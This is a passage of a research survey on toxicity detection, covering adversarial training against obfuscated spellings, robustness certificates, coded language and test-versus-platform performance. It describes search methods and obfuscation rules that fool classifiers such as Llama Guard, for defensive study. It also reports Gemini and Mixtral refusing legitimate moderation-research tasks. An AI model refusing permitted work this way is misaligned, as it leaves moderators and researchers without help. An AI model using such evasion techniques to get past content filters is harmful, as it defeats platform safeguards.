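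Suppose *S* contains three versions of an insulting comment, which the model scores 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25. A common loss for a toxic text is the negative logarithm of its score, which gives 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. Adversarial training uses only the largest loss, 1.39. If training raises the lowest score from 0.25 to 0.60, the loss for that version falls to 0.51, and the version that scores 0.50 then has the largest loss.

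A program can calculate which way to nudge each pixel in an image to increase the loss. Text has no character halfway between "i" and "1", so a program has to try whole replacements, and there are too many to test them all. In a comment of 20 six-letter words, replacing one letter in each of three words with any of ten symbols gives about 246 million combinations.

Programs therefore search a small part of the set. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a search method developed at Amazon Web Services. Like Ye and Le's method for NoisyHate, it ranks words by how much the classifier's score changes when each one is hidden. Starting with the most influential word, it tries misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms until the classifier labels the text harmless or the program reaches its limit on changes.

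On a dataset of offensive tweets, this search took about 48 queries per tweet and fooled the classifier on 72.2% of them. Beam search, a broader method that tracks several partly altered versions of a tweet at once, took about 442 queries and succeeded on 90.1%. Many tweets that survived the quick search could therefore still be altered to fool the classifier. A developer who trains on the results of a quick search is minimising an underestimate of the largest loss.

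### Where the altered examples come from

The simplest approach is fixed data augmentation, in which a program alters the training texts once and adds the results to the training set. These examples stay the same as the model improves. Repeated adversarial training searches again after each stretch of training, so it can find whichever altered version the model now handles worst. This is closer to the objective but takes much more computation. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) report in *TaeBench* that running 20 variants of ToxicTrap on the toxic comments in one test set took about 30 hours.

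As a compromise, Bespalov and colleagues trained a classifier on the original texts, searched once for alterations that fooled it, added the altered texts to the training set and continued training. Their objective adds the loss on the altered text to the loss on the original, so training penalizes errors on both.

People can also write the examples. In *Learning from the Worst* (2021), Vidgen and colleagues asked trained annotators to write texts that a hate speech classifier would get wrong. The researchers retrained the classifier on those texts, and the annotators then tried to fool the new version. Four rounds produced about 40,000 texts. Human writers can change an argument, a target or a tone, which a program that swaps letters and synonyms can't do. But training on such texts doesn't necessarily protect a classifier against altered characters. The classifier in Bitton and colleagues'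 normalisation test had been trained over several of these rounds, and invisible characters still lowered its score sharply.

### Searching again after training

In one example from Bespalov and colleagues, a classifier scored the phrase "the village idiot" as 93% toxic. Replacing "idiot" with a cruder synonym lowered the score to less than 0.1%. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 87%.

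The retrained classifiers might have learned to recognise only the particular alterations in their training set, so the researchers ran ToxicTrap on them again. The table shows how often ToxicTrap found an altered version that the classifier missed, counting only toxic texts that the classifier had detected in their original form.

| Classifier | Fooled before adversarial training | Fooled afterwards |
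|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw), toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw), several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, three classes | 72.2% | 11.2% |

After adversarial training, the tweet classifier was hard to fool, but the search still fooled both Jigsaw classifiers more often than not, though this took more effort. For the simpler Jigsaw classifier, the average number of queries rose from 48 to 104, and the share of words altered rose from 6.8% to 13.0%. The F1 score on ordinary comments stayed at 0.823.

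The researchers also trained a tweet classifier on alterations from five older attack programs and then tested it with ToxicTrap, which it had not trained on. ToxicTrap fooled this classifier on only 6.1% of tweets. However, the broader training lowered the F1 score on ordinary tweets from 0.730 to 0.685 and recall from 0.710 to 0.641.

ToxicTrap, which Bespalov and colleagues call an "unseen" attack in this experiment, makes the same kinds of changes that the five older programs made between them: inserting, deleting and swapping characters, substituting look-alikes, and replacing words with synonyms. The result shows that the classifier could withstand a new way of searching through familiar alterations, but it provides little evidence about how the classifier would handle a kind of alteration that none of the programs had used.

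### From 940,000 examples to 264,000

Zhu and colleagues, also at Amazon, wanted a collection of altered texts that developers could use without running a search themselves. They ran 25 attack recipes against three classifiers of their own. Each recipe combined permitted alterations, limits and a search method. The attacks produced 936,742 altered toxic texts, which they then filtered.

| Filter | Texts removed | Texts left |
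|---|---|---|
| None | | 936,742 |
| Exact duplicates | 461,494 | 475,248 |
| Poor grammar | 50,200 | 425,048 |
| Unnatural wording | 23,266 | 401,782 |
| Not toxic, according to two models | 137,110 | 264,672 |

More than two-thirds of the discarded texts were duplicates, produced when several recipes made the same change to the same comment. Most of the others were discarded because they no longer seemed toxic. Synonym replacement can easily remove an insult instead of disguising it. One recipe changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a complaint about the people running Seattle. The classifier correctly stopped flagging the comment, but the program counted this as a successful attack. Training on the altered comment with its old label would train a model to treat "capable geeks" as abuse.

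The last filter probably also removed many valid examples. Before this step, people judged 88% of a sample of 200 texts to be toxic, which implies that about 48,000 of the 401,782 texts were not. The filter removed almost three times that many. It kept a text only if both a language model and a RoBERTa classifier classified it as toxic, so well-disguised insults were among the texts most likely to be removed.

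The filter for unnatural wording may have had a similar effect. The people who labeled its training data were instructed to consider whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, apparently as a sign of unnatural text. Obfuscated text fits that description, so TaeBench may underrepresent the texts that moderators most need to catch.

Although the recipes targeted only three small classifiers, many of the alterations also worked on other systems. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 44% of the original toxic Jigsaw comments and 77% of the altered ones. OpenAI's moderation service missed 24% of the original Jigsaw comments and 22% of the altered ones, but on tweets its miss rate rose from 25% to 36%.

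### Why harmless texts must be altered too

Zhu and colleagues then used the collection to train two detectors, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier. They also made a matching set of altered harmless texts by running the same recipes in reverse to find changes that made a classifier flag them. The percentages in the table below are error rates on altered texts.

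| Training data | DistilBERT, toxic missed | DistilBERT, harmless flagged | Detoxify, toxic missed | Detoxify, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 75% | 56% | 54% | 2% |
| Plus unfiltered altered toxic texts | 17% | 76% | 23% | 24% |
| Plus TaeBench | 15% | 75% | 23% | 23% |
| Plus TaeBench and an equal share of altered harmless texts | 16% | 53% | 23% | 4% |

Training on altered toxic texts cut the miss rate sharply but made both detectors flag many more harmless texts. When every altered text in the training data is toxic, a model can lower its loss by treating alteration as evidence of toxicity. Adding altered harmless texts to the training data makes this shortcut unreliable. With enough of them, false positives fell back to roughly their original level, and the miss rate hardly changed.

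The false-positive rates are much higher than users would see on a live platform, because the researchers selected harmless texts that already fooled a classifier. The Detoxify figures also seem to come from very few texts. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 126, the size of the harmless tweet set, but not out of the 1,575 harmless Jigsaw comments the researchers reported using. If the figures do come from the tweets, the rise from 2% to 23% is from two tweets to 29.

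Training on an unfiltered sample of the same size reduced misses almost as much as training on the filtered TaeBench data, so careful filtering may matter more for testing detectors fairly than for improving them. Adding TaeBench to the training data changed F1 on ordinary comments by less than two points.

Zhu and colleagues say that training on TaeBench protects a detector against unseen attacks. The test texts came from different comments than the training texts, but the researchers don't describe keeping any attack recipe out of training or report a new search against the retrained detectors. In the 2023 study, a new search still fooled a retrained DistilBERT classifier on 60% of Jigsaw comments. The two models had different training data, but the contrast suggests that a 15% miss rate on a fixed collection greatly understates how often a classifier would miss texts from people who keep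 trying to evade it.

### Altered Korean text

Korean spelling offers many ways to disguise a word. Writers combine letters into syllable blocks, and changing one letter in a block often leaves the word sounding almost the same. For example, readers can recognise 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans") in the altered form 헌쿡인 열어분.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, derived rules from altered text that people had posted on travel and map websites. The rules fall into five groups: changes of sound, changes of shape, switches to other scripts, rearranged syllables or spaces, and inserted symbols. To build their dataset, KOTOX, the researchers took 2,294 pairs of a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart and altered each pair three times, combining two to four groups of rules each time. They applied the same kinds of alteration to both sentences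 in a pair, so alteration alone doesn't reveal which one is toxic.

The study reports F1 scores, not accuracy, for three existing toxicity classifiers before and after further training.

| Further training | HateBERT, plain | HateBERT, altered | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, altered | XLM-R, plain | XLM-R, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.56 | 36.28 | 33.29 | 33.61 | 79.28 | 56.80 |
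| Plain text | 76.69 | 65.88 | 91.86 | 69.98 | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| Altered text | 77.19 | 71.65 | 92.02 | 84.97 | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| Both | 78.44 | 71.32 | 92.68 | 86.94 | 96.16 | 88.13 |

HateBERT and RoBERTa initially scored close to a model that gives every sentence the same label. Much of their improvement therefore has nothing to do with altered spelling. Comparing the second and third rows better isolates the effect of training on altered sentences instead of plain ones. On altered text, it raised the score by 6 points for HateBERT, 15 for RoBERTa and 36 for XLM-R, a multilingual model. Training on plain text had made XLM-R excellent at plain Korean but slightly worse at altered Korean.

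None of the classifiers performed worse on plain text after training on altered text. This may be partly because the altered set contains three versions of every pair, which gave the models more training examples.

Rearranged syllables and inserted symbols remained the hardest alterations for HateBERT after adversarial training, with error rates of 35% and 36%, compared with 27% for changes of sound. The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so these results cover only types of alteration used in training.

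Lee and colleagues collected 144 altered reviews written by people, but used them only to test whether language models could restore normal spelling. After training on KOTOX, the language model Qwen2.5 improved by 21 points on sentences altered by rules and 11 points on the human-written reviews, on a 100-point scale measuring how many short runs of characters match the correct text. About half of the gain therefore carried over to human writing, but it is unknown whether the same holds for detecting toxicity.

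### Training on one alteration and testing on another

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, tested directly whether training on one kind of alteration helps with another. Their dataset, DynEscape, contains about 38,000 English comments, half toxic and half harmless, divided equally among nine types of alteration:

- inserted symbols
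- repeated characters
- swapped characters
- dropped characters
- look-alike characters
- letters masked with symbols, as in "i\*iot"
- abbreviations and slang
- an introduction in which the writer claims to be an expert
- unrelated harmless words in front of the comment

The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier on each of the nine types and tested it on all nine. The table shows the accuracy for some of the combinations. Random guessing would give 50%.

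| Trained on | Tested on repeated | Tested on dropped | Tested on swapped | Tested on look-alikes | Tested on harmless words in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 83.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Dropped | 60.2% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 72.0% | 50.1% |
| Swapped | 51.1% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Look-alikes | 68.5% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| All nine types | 84.4% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 81.8% | 91.1% |

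Training on repeated characters didn't help with any other type of obfuscation. The classifier scored 50.00% on five of them, which suggests that it gave every text the same label. Training on dropped characters helped a great deal with swapped ones, and vice versa, perhaps because both break a word into similarly unfamiliar tokens. They didn't help equally with look-alikes, though. Training on dropped characters gave 72.0%, while training on swapped characters gave only 52.9%.

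No training on altered spelling helped with text padded with harmless words, because the insult in such text is still spelled normally.

These results probably understate how well training carries over on a live platform. The researchers kept only altered texts that had got past an existing detector, and their program altered about a fifth of the words in a text, more than most people would. But the test is still the clearest evidence that training that helps with one type of alteration may not help with another. Training one classifier on all nine types worked about as well as training a separate classifier for each, so a developer loses little by including every known type.

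### Adding new alterations without forgetting old ones

Developers don't know every type of obfuscation in advance. Whenever a new type appears, they could retrain from scratch on the full collection or train the existing model on the new type only. The second option takes less compute, but the model may become less accurate on earlier types. In the 2024 experiment, a classifier trained on the nine types one after another ended with 91.7% accuracy on the last type and 54.3% on the first.

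The researchers reduced this forgetting by storing some examples of each earlier type. They included these examples in later training and penalized the model for representing them differently from before. With this method, called DynDetect, accuracy on the first type ended at 82.5%.

ContiGuard (Kang et al., 2026) uses the same nine types and adds two components. First, GPT-4o-mini notes what the altered text in each post probably means and any signs of toxicity, and the detector combines these notes with the post. Second, training strengthens the internal features that push the toxic and harmless scores in opposite directions and suppresses those that push both the same way.

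| Method | Average accuracy after all nine types |
|---|---|
| One type after another, with no protection against forgetting | 78.26% |
| All types at once | 85.88% |
| ContiGuard | 86.47% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.67% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's hints | 81.97% |

ContiGuard slightly outperformed a BERT classifier trained on all the data at once. Much of its advantage depended on the hints, since its accuracy fell by 4.5 points without them. GPT-4o-mini on its own reached only 69.5% on the altered texts, so it was more useful for assisting the trained detector than for moderating text by itself.

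The researchers measured forgetting by recording which features separated toxic from harmless texts after each stage of training and checking how many still did so later. ContiGuard's retention rate stayed above 80% throughout. This is an indirect measure, because a model can keep its features and still combine them badly. Accuracy on the earliest obfuscation types is a better measure of what a platform would lose.

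The size of the forgetting problem is also uncertain. For sequential training without protection against forgetting, the 2024 study reported an average accuracy of 65.6%, while the 2026 study reported 79.5% for what appears to be the same order of types. Four other methods have identical results in both studies. If the later figure is right, unprotected training causes much less forgetting than the earlier study suggested, and the protective methods improve on it by correspondingly less.

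ContiGuard doesn't recognise a new type of alteration until it is trained on examples. In the experiment, it received 2,584 labelled training texts for each type. On a platform, moderators would first have to notice a new trick, then collect and label posts that use it, and the trick would keep working in the meantime. The extra training took only about nine minutes per type with a fifth of the data.

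Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, the set of toxic social media comments with altered spellings. It detected more than 80% of them, compared with 67.2% for Perspective, the best detector in the original NoisyHate study. Repeated characters, dropped characters and digits in place of letters appear in both datasets. The result is therefore good evidence that training on alterations made by a program can help detect those made by people, at least when the types are similar. But because NoisyHate contains only toxic comments, the gain could also come from flagging odd spelling more readily.

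ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when it trained on 20% to 60% of the DynEscape data than when it trained on all of it. The researchers attribute this to DynEscape's alterations being more extreme than those real users make. If they are right, too much training of this kind fits a detector to the program that made the examples and makes it worse at classifying people's posts.

### What a certificate guarantees

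Even if a search finds no alteration that fools a model, one may still exist. A robustness certificate rules this out for one text, *x*, and one defined set of altered versions, *S*(*x*). It guarantees that the model gives the same decision for every version in the set, including those nobody has tried.

When the set of possible alterations is small, a developer can check every one. For example, if a writer may replace one letter of "idiot" with any of ten symbols, "You are an idiot" has 50 altered versions. If the model scores the original and all 50 versions at 0.74 or higher, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 will catch them all.

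With 246 million versions, the developer instead has to calculate a lower bound on their scores. If the bound is above the threshold, the text gets a certificate. The bound is usually lower than the lowest actual score, so a text may not get a certificate even though no alteration in the set would evade the classifier. The developer can also shrink the set before classification. If normalisation or a robust encoding turns every version of a word into the same input, a single score covers them all.

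A certificate covers only the alterations on the developer's list. In the example, "iidiot" has an extra letter instead of a replaced one, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same, even if it is wrong, so a model that permits an insult in every spelling could get a certificate for that text too.

The objective and the certificate both assume that every permitted version of a text deserves the same label, which can be false even when only the spelling changes. If the permitted changes include switching capitals and replacing letters with digits, a comment about the A55 road can also be an altered version of an insult containing "ass", and the classifier can't give it both labels.

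The assumption fails completely for coded language. To cover the anti-vaccination groups that called themselves "dinner party", a developer would have to add that phrase to the permitted versions of "anti-vaccination group". The developer would need to know the code already, because no rule about characters or dictionary synonyms would produce it. Even then, the guarantee would be harmful, because the model would have to treat every mention of a dinner party, including an ordinary invitation, as a mention of the group.

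## What context does a moderator need to recognise coded language?

Suppose some users of a town's online forum have started calling retired people "teapots", much as anti-vaccination groups used "dinner party" as code. "I bought two teapots at the market" is about crockery, but "Teapots shouldn't be allowed to vote" insults older people, which the forum's rules forbid.

If "teapot" is a coded insult for pensioners, a filter that blocks the word also removes a shopper's post about crockery, while a filter that ignores it publishes the insult. A classifier or a language model can do better when the surrounding words show which meaning is intended, such as when a post complains about how teapots vote. But "There are too many teapots in this town" could be a complaint about either gift shops or pensioners.

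### Four kinds of context

| Context | What it could reveal about "too many teapots" | Data needed | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the sentence | Whether the sentence makes sense if it is about crockery | The post itself | None beyond checking the post |
| Conversation | Whether the writer is replying to a photo of a shop window or to news of a retirement home | Earlier posts, titles, images | The system also processes other people's posts |
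| Habits of the author and community | Whether this writer, or this forum, often uses the word for people | Posting histories, group membership | A lasting profile of each user |
| Current events and slang | When and why the word took on its second meaning | News, glossaries, recent posts from many communities | Little for the author, but somebody has to monitor the communities |

The rest of the sentence is the easiest context to get, but it often isn't enough. In *IYKYK*, a study of two extremist forums, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025) note that members also use their special vocabulary to discuss harmless subjects, to show that they belong. A sentence can therefore contain a group's code word without any hostile words around it.

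Users sometimes explain a code in the same conversation where they use it. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examines the comments under a single TikTok video of an Elon Musk speech, which had drawn 131,000 comments within days. Far-right users posted coded emoji, numbers and symbols, and some explained to others how to use them correctly. A moderator would need to see the whole thread, rather than each comment separately, to learn the code from these explanations.

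Information about the author can settle cases that the conversation leaves open, and Meta's experimental prompt already included an account's biography and recent posts. But a person's history is weak evidence about any one post. A forum member who has used "teapot" as an insult may still use the word literally. De Kock and colleagues, whose dataset links each post to a user ID and a date, warn that such data could support unjust profiling, and they share it only with verified researchers. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) also warn that software that exposes hidden language could expose the codes that protect activists and marginalised groups.

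Knowledge of current events differs from the other kinds because a platform can collect it once and apply it to everyone. It also goes out of date fastest. If the forum's users adopted "teapot" last week, after a councillor said that pensioners only sit around drinking tea, a model trained last year had no examples of that usage in its training data.

### Why studies disagree about conversations

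In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues found no evidence that showing a classifier the preceding comment improved its performance. They tested several classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tried several ways of adding the context. In one of their experiments, though, human annotators gave about 5% of the comments the opposite label when they couldn't see what came before.

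That 5% explains much of the result. If context reverses the correct label for 50 of 1,000 test comments, a classifier that used the conversation perfectly could gain at most five percentage points of accuracy from those comments. If it resolved only ten of the 50, it would gain one point, which it could easily lose by misreading the extra text on the other 950.

*Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021) notes that posts whose toxicity depends on the previous post are rare in existing datasets. A classifier trained on such data therefore tends to disregard context and fails on the few posts that need it.

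Yu, Blanco and Hong got a different result in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection: Conversational Context Does Matter* (2022), where they labelled Reddit comments as hate speech, counter speech (a reply that opposes hate) or neutral. Seeing the preceding comment changed people's judgments of most comments, and neural networks classified the comments significantly better when they received it too. The choice of categories probably contributed to this result, because a classifier often can't identify counter speech from the reply alone. For example, "That's disgusting" opposes hate when it answers an insult but may express hate when it answers a wedding photo.

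The labels matter as much as the choice of comments. If annotators see only "There are too many teapots in this town", they will probably label it harmless. If a classifier then flags the reply because of the news about the retirement home in the thread, it is marked wrong, even though it interpreted the reply more accurately than the annotators did. A classifier can get credit for using the conversation only if the annotators have read it too.

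The two results are compatible because conversational context improves average accuracy only slightly on an ordinary sample of comments, but much more on comments that are ambiguous without it. Coded language probably falls mostly in the ambiguous group, though none of these three studies tested coded terms specifically. Operators also can't assume that a commercial filter uses the conversation at all, since Twitch's AutoMod blocked the same hateful messages whether or not harmless ones appeared between them.

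### When the moderator already has the definition

Researchers often call a coded expression a dog whistle. "Soy", for example, ordinarily refers to a bean, but some online communities also use it to insult men they consider weak and liberal. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise such expressions, first without giving the models any definitions.

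The test had 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress. Fifty contained a coded term, and 25 of the others used a word from the list of codes in its ordinary sense. A model had to decide whether a sentence contained a code, identify it and define it. Sixty-two paid crowd workers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from a list of options.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with a few examples |
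|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a coded term? | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Which term is it? | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

Every model outperformed the crowd workers, who were not specialists. But accuracy fell with each step, and models sometimes correctly detected that a sentence contained a code but identified another provocative word as the code. A platform that recorded only the yes-or-no answer would overestimate the model's ability to interpret coded language.

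Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by supplying the definition. They gave the model a term, its coded meaning and usually nine or ten sentences containing the term, and asked it to pick out the sentences that used the code. To reduce errors, they repeated the question and kept only the answers that never changed. With repetition, GPT-4's precision on coded uses reached 96.2%, but the method lowered recall because it discarded any sentence for which the model's answers varied. The test covered just 13 terms and 124 sentences, and included only sentences on which two annotators agreed.

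GPT-4 has long since been superseded, but the researchers' next test is still informative because it used a much larger and messier sample. They ran the method, with three repetitions, on about 100,000 passages that contained a listed term. GPT-4 marked 16,550 as coded. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% were correctly marked.

Some of those errors came from the glossary, which defined "terrorist" as a code that casts Muslims in general as a threat, whereas Reddit users also applied the word to liberals. If such cases count as correct detections, precision rises to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, GPT-4 identified the coded meaning but misclassified speakers who referred to it without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress who warned that the campaign against terrorism might become a war against Islam.

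Kruk and colleagues checked only passages that GPT-4 had marked as coded, so nobody knows how many coded uses remain among the other 83,000 or so. That doesn't matter much for building a dataset, but a moderator who wanted to remove coded abuse would need to know how much had been missed.

Two of the four models, Gemini and Mixtral, also tended to refuse the task when sentences contained words such as "terrorists" or "fatherless". De Kock and colleagues also got occasional refusals, mostly when the prompt didn't mention the research purpose. Safety training that stops a model from producing hateful text can also stop it from explaining such text to a moderator.

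### Working out an unfamiliar word

When a code is new, moderators have examples of its use but no definition. De Kock and colleagues tested how much a language model can learn from such examples. They collected 19.4 million public posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The numbers below come from their 2025 preprint. They presented the study at a conference in March 2026.

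For each forum, a statistical method selected 3,050 words that seemed characteristic of the group. An expert on that group's rhetoric then judged which were in-group language, confirming 1,401 for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Of seven language models tested on reproducing these judgements, Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 score of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront.

Incels was easier partly because its users build new words from a few standard parts. A model that has seen "-cel" (from "incel") in one word can guess that "gymcel" belongs to the same vocabulary. Without such words, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0%.

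Detailed instructions, which named the forum and its ideology, raised the best scores by about ten points. When posts containing the word were added, the models recognised more of the in-group words but also wrongly labelled more of the ordinary words as in-group. De Kock and colleagues suggest that information about where the posts came from made the models more likely to label a word as in-group. Information about a writer's community could bias a moderator in the same way, making "teapot" look suspicious wherever a member of the forum uses it.

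Example posts were much more useful for explaining words. Llama 3.3 wrote definitions of 300 in-group terms per forum under each set of conditions, and experts graded them. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt contained only the word and a general description of in-group language, compared with 90.3% when it contained full instructions and ten example posts. For Stormfront, 73.5% were correct with ten examples, barely more than with one.

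The researchers attribute the difference to Stormfront's greater use of acronyms and symbols. One post ended with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", a Ku Klux Klan slogan. Llama 3.3 expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". This guess fits the post well, and more posts with the same ending would have done little to correct it, because the text around an acronym doesn't contain the words it stands for.

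Examples can also mislead. "Apache" refers on these forums to a transphobic meme as well as to a helicopter, but all ten example posts happened to be about helicopters. If coded uses make up only 5% of a word's total uses, for example, a random sample of ten posts has a 60% chance of containing none.

A developer can also train a model on a community's language. De Kock and colleagues continued training a smaller model on about 9 million posts from each of two forums, Incels and Stormfront, then trained it to grade other extremist posts by how urgently they needed intervention. Its macro F1 was 64.6 without the forum posts, 68.1 with those from Incels, 63.8 with those from Stormfront and 66.7 with both. When the model graded how radical posts were, each of the three additions raised the score by at least three points. The graded posts were mostly jihadist or far-right, so the extra training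 sometimes helped even with ideologies that the forum didn't share.

### Finding codes that nobody has listed

All these methods start with a word that is already under suspicion. On a live platform, someone first has to notice that an ordinary word such as "teapot" has become suspicious, and software is still poor at this.

Sasse and colleagues built a test called FETCH!, in which a system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known codes in them, and has to find the rest. They used three collections: 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, each containing a code; about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right; and 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a listed term.

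EarShot, a system for finding coded language, converts every post into a vector and finds the posts nearest to those that contain known codes, on the assumption that people write similar things around different codes. One version asks a language model to list the coded terms in these neighbouring posts. Another version, which needs fewer resources, keeps only the neighbouring posts that a classifier or language model labels as hateful or coded, and extracts their keywords.

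The score below, F0.5, combines precision and recall but weights precision more, because people would have to review every suggestion. A perfect score is 100.

| Collection | Best older method, F0.5 | EarShot, F0.5 | EarShot, precision | EarShot, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a code in every post | 5.91 | 23.29 | 20.31% | 56.30% |
| Gab | 1.86 | 5.70 | 14.81% | 1.65% |
| Twitter | 2.47 | 4.63 | 10.00% | 1.47% |

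On tweets, the collection most like an ordinary platform, one version of EarShot missed more than 98% of the codes, and nine of every ten suggestions it made were wrong. Another version found 60.29% of the codes, but its precision was 0.94%, so a reviewer would read about 106 suggestions for each correct one. These precision figures are somewhat too low because genuine codes that weren't on the researchers' list counted as errors. The language models were also small and are now old.

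No system found emoji codes. The systems also missed terms with a common ordinary meaning, such as "Federal Reserve", and many recent ones, such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after white men killed a Black man who was out running. On Gab, the hate speech classifier that filtered EarShot's posts favoured open slurs, which made it a poor first filter for coded language, and a much simpler method based on word similarity found more of the subtle terms.

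Researchers at American University have tried dividing the work between people and software. Their project, *Unmasking Antisemitism*, tracks coded terms from the small circles that invent them until they spread or disappear. According to The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026), written by the project's leaders, their software picks out terms that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform, then measures how similar the words around them are to the words around known antisemitic terms.

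In *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, Melillo, Emami and colleagues set up a contest in early 2024. Three teams looked for new terms in posts that had been collected from lightly moderated platforms using 24 known terms. One team used only people, one relied mainly on software, and in the third a person checked the software's suggestions. Experts then judged which terms were antisemitic, newly emerging and still in use a month later.

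| Team | Terms submitted | New antisemitic terms | Coded terms among these | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Software | 129 | 15 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 40 | 12 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The mixed team had the best F1 score, and Melillo and colleagues recommend combining people with software. However, the software team found the most coded language, with 11 coded terms compared with two for each of the other teams. Most of the mixed team's discoveries were openly antisemitic. The software team also needed human help. It originally returned 815 terms, which members of the human team cut to 129 before the scoring. Without that step, fewer than 2% of its suggestions would have been new antisemitic terms.

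These are small numbers, and researchers from the human team also judged the results, including their own. Only five of the 32 new terms turned up on more than one team's list, so all three teams probably missed many others, which would make their true recall lower.

One of the search terms was "skype", which some users had adopted in 2016 as a code for Jews. It brought in 45.31% of the 47,186 posts, but the great majority were about the video-calling app, and all three teams gave up on the "skype" posts. A platform that had banned the word would have removed thousands of harmless posts to catch a code that had mostly died out.

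### What a glossary can and can't supply

An LLM moderator can fail on a coded post because nothing in its training or prompt connects the code word with its meaning, such as "teapot" with retired people. It can also have that information and still not work out what the writer means in that post.

According to De Kock and colleagues, models lack this knowledge partly because developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't reproduce it. A glossary can fill the gap without retraining. Software searches each post for listed terms and adds the entries for any it finds to the prompt, beside the policy. For our forum, an entry might read "teapot: sometimes a derogatory word for retired people on this forum; usually the object." A model not trained on the code could then recognise the insult about voting. An entry for "KLASP" would be even more useful, because context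 alone can't reveal what the letters stand for.

The lookup works only if somebody keeps the list current. The American Jewish Committee's glossary of antisemitic terms, which several of these projects used, grew from 46 entries to 70 in about three years. The lookup also needs a matching string, so it would miss "teap0t" unless the platform normalised the spelling first.

Direct evidence that a glossary improves detection is weaker than it appears. In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues trained one classifier on whole posts and another on the words around listed codes. They report that flagging a post whenever either classifier flagged it raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.96. However, the test set had only 132 posts, 95 of them antisemitic, and the published figures conflict. The code-based classifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly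 flagged about 34 of the 37 other posts. Because the combined method accepts every flag, it would repeat those errors and its precision would be below 0.74, but the paper reports 0.92.

A moderator also can't tell from a glossary entry how a writer is using the word. "Please stop calling my parents teapots" matches the entry and is about retired people, but it breaks no rule. In Silent Signals, GPT-4 made this kind of mistake even with the correct definition in its prompt, so a newer glossary wouldn't have helped. A system that only checks for a match can remove harmless sentences about sensitive subjects, as AutoMod did.

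Step-by-step reasoning ought to help with this second kind of failure, because a model could use it to work out who is speaking and whether they endorse the insult, but it can't supply a missing fact. In Guo and colleagues' test of sound-alike Chinese spellings, reasoning made GPT-4o miss more comments, whereas giving it the pronunciation helped. Facts aren't always enough either, since models in SinoGlyphBench often restored the message acceptably but still chose the wrong label.

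Neither result shows what reasoning adds once the model has the fact it needs. Guo and colleagues report the effects of reasoning and pronunciation separately. Kruk and colleagues supplied definitions and asked GPT-4 to explain every label, but had no version without explanations. A fair test would give a model the same coded, ordinary and quoted uses of a word under four conditions: with the glossary entry, with reasoning, with both and with neither. If reasoning helps in the way its supporters expect, the gain should appear mainly when the model has the entry, and mainly on posts like the one from the pensioners' child.

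## Why do test scores overstate performance on live platforms?

A detector can score well on a standard test but, on a live platform, flag mostly innocent posts or miss most of what a determined evader writes. Violating text usually makes up a far larger share of tests than of live posts, and it often uses spellings that a program generated or that people used years ago. Tests also use a fixed set of posts, whereas someone whose post is removed from a platform can change it and try again.

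### Violations are rarer than in the tests

Researchers need enough abusive examples to measure detection, so they often make about half of a test set abusive. This makes precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually abusive, look much higher than it would be on a platform where abuse is rarer. Suppose a detector misses 10% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. About 98% of its flags would be correct on a test set that is half abusive, but only about 31% would be correct on a platform where 1% of posts are abusive. The mix of posts doesn't by itself distort the miss rate, which depends only on the abusive ones.

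| | Test set | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 1,000 | 990,000 |
| Violations caught | 900 | 9,000 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 20 | 19,800 |
| Precision | 98% | 31% |

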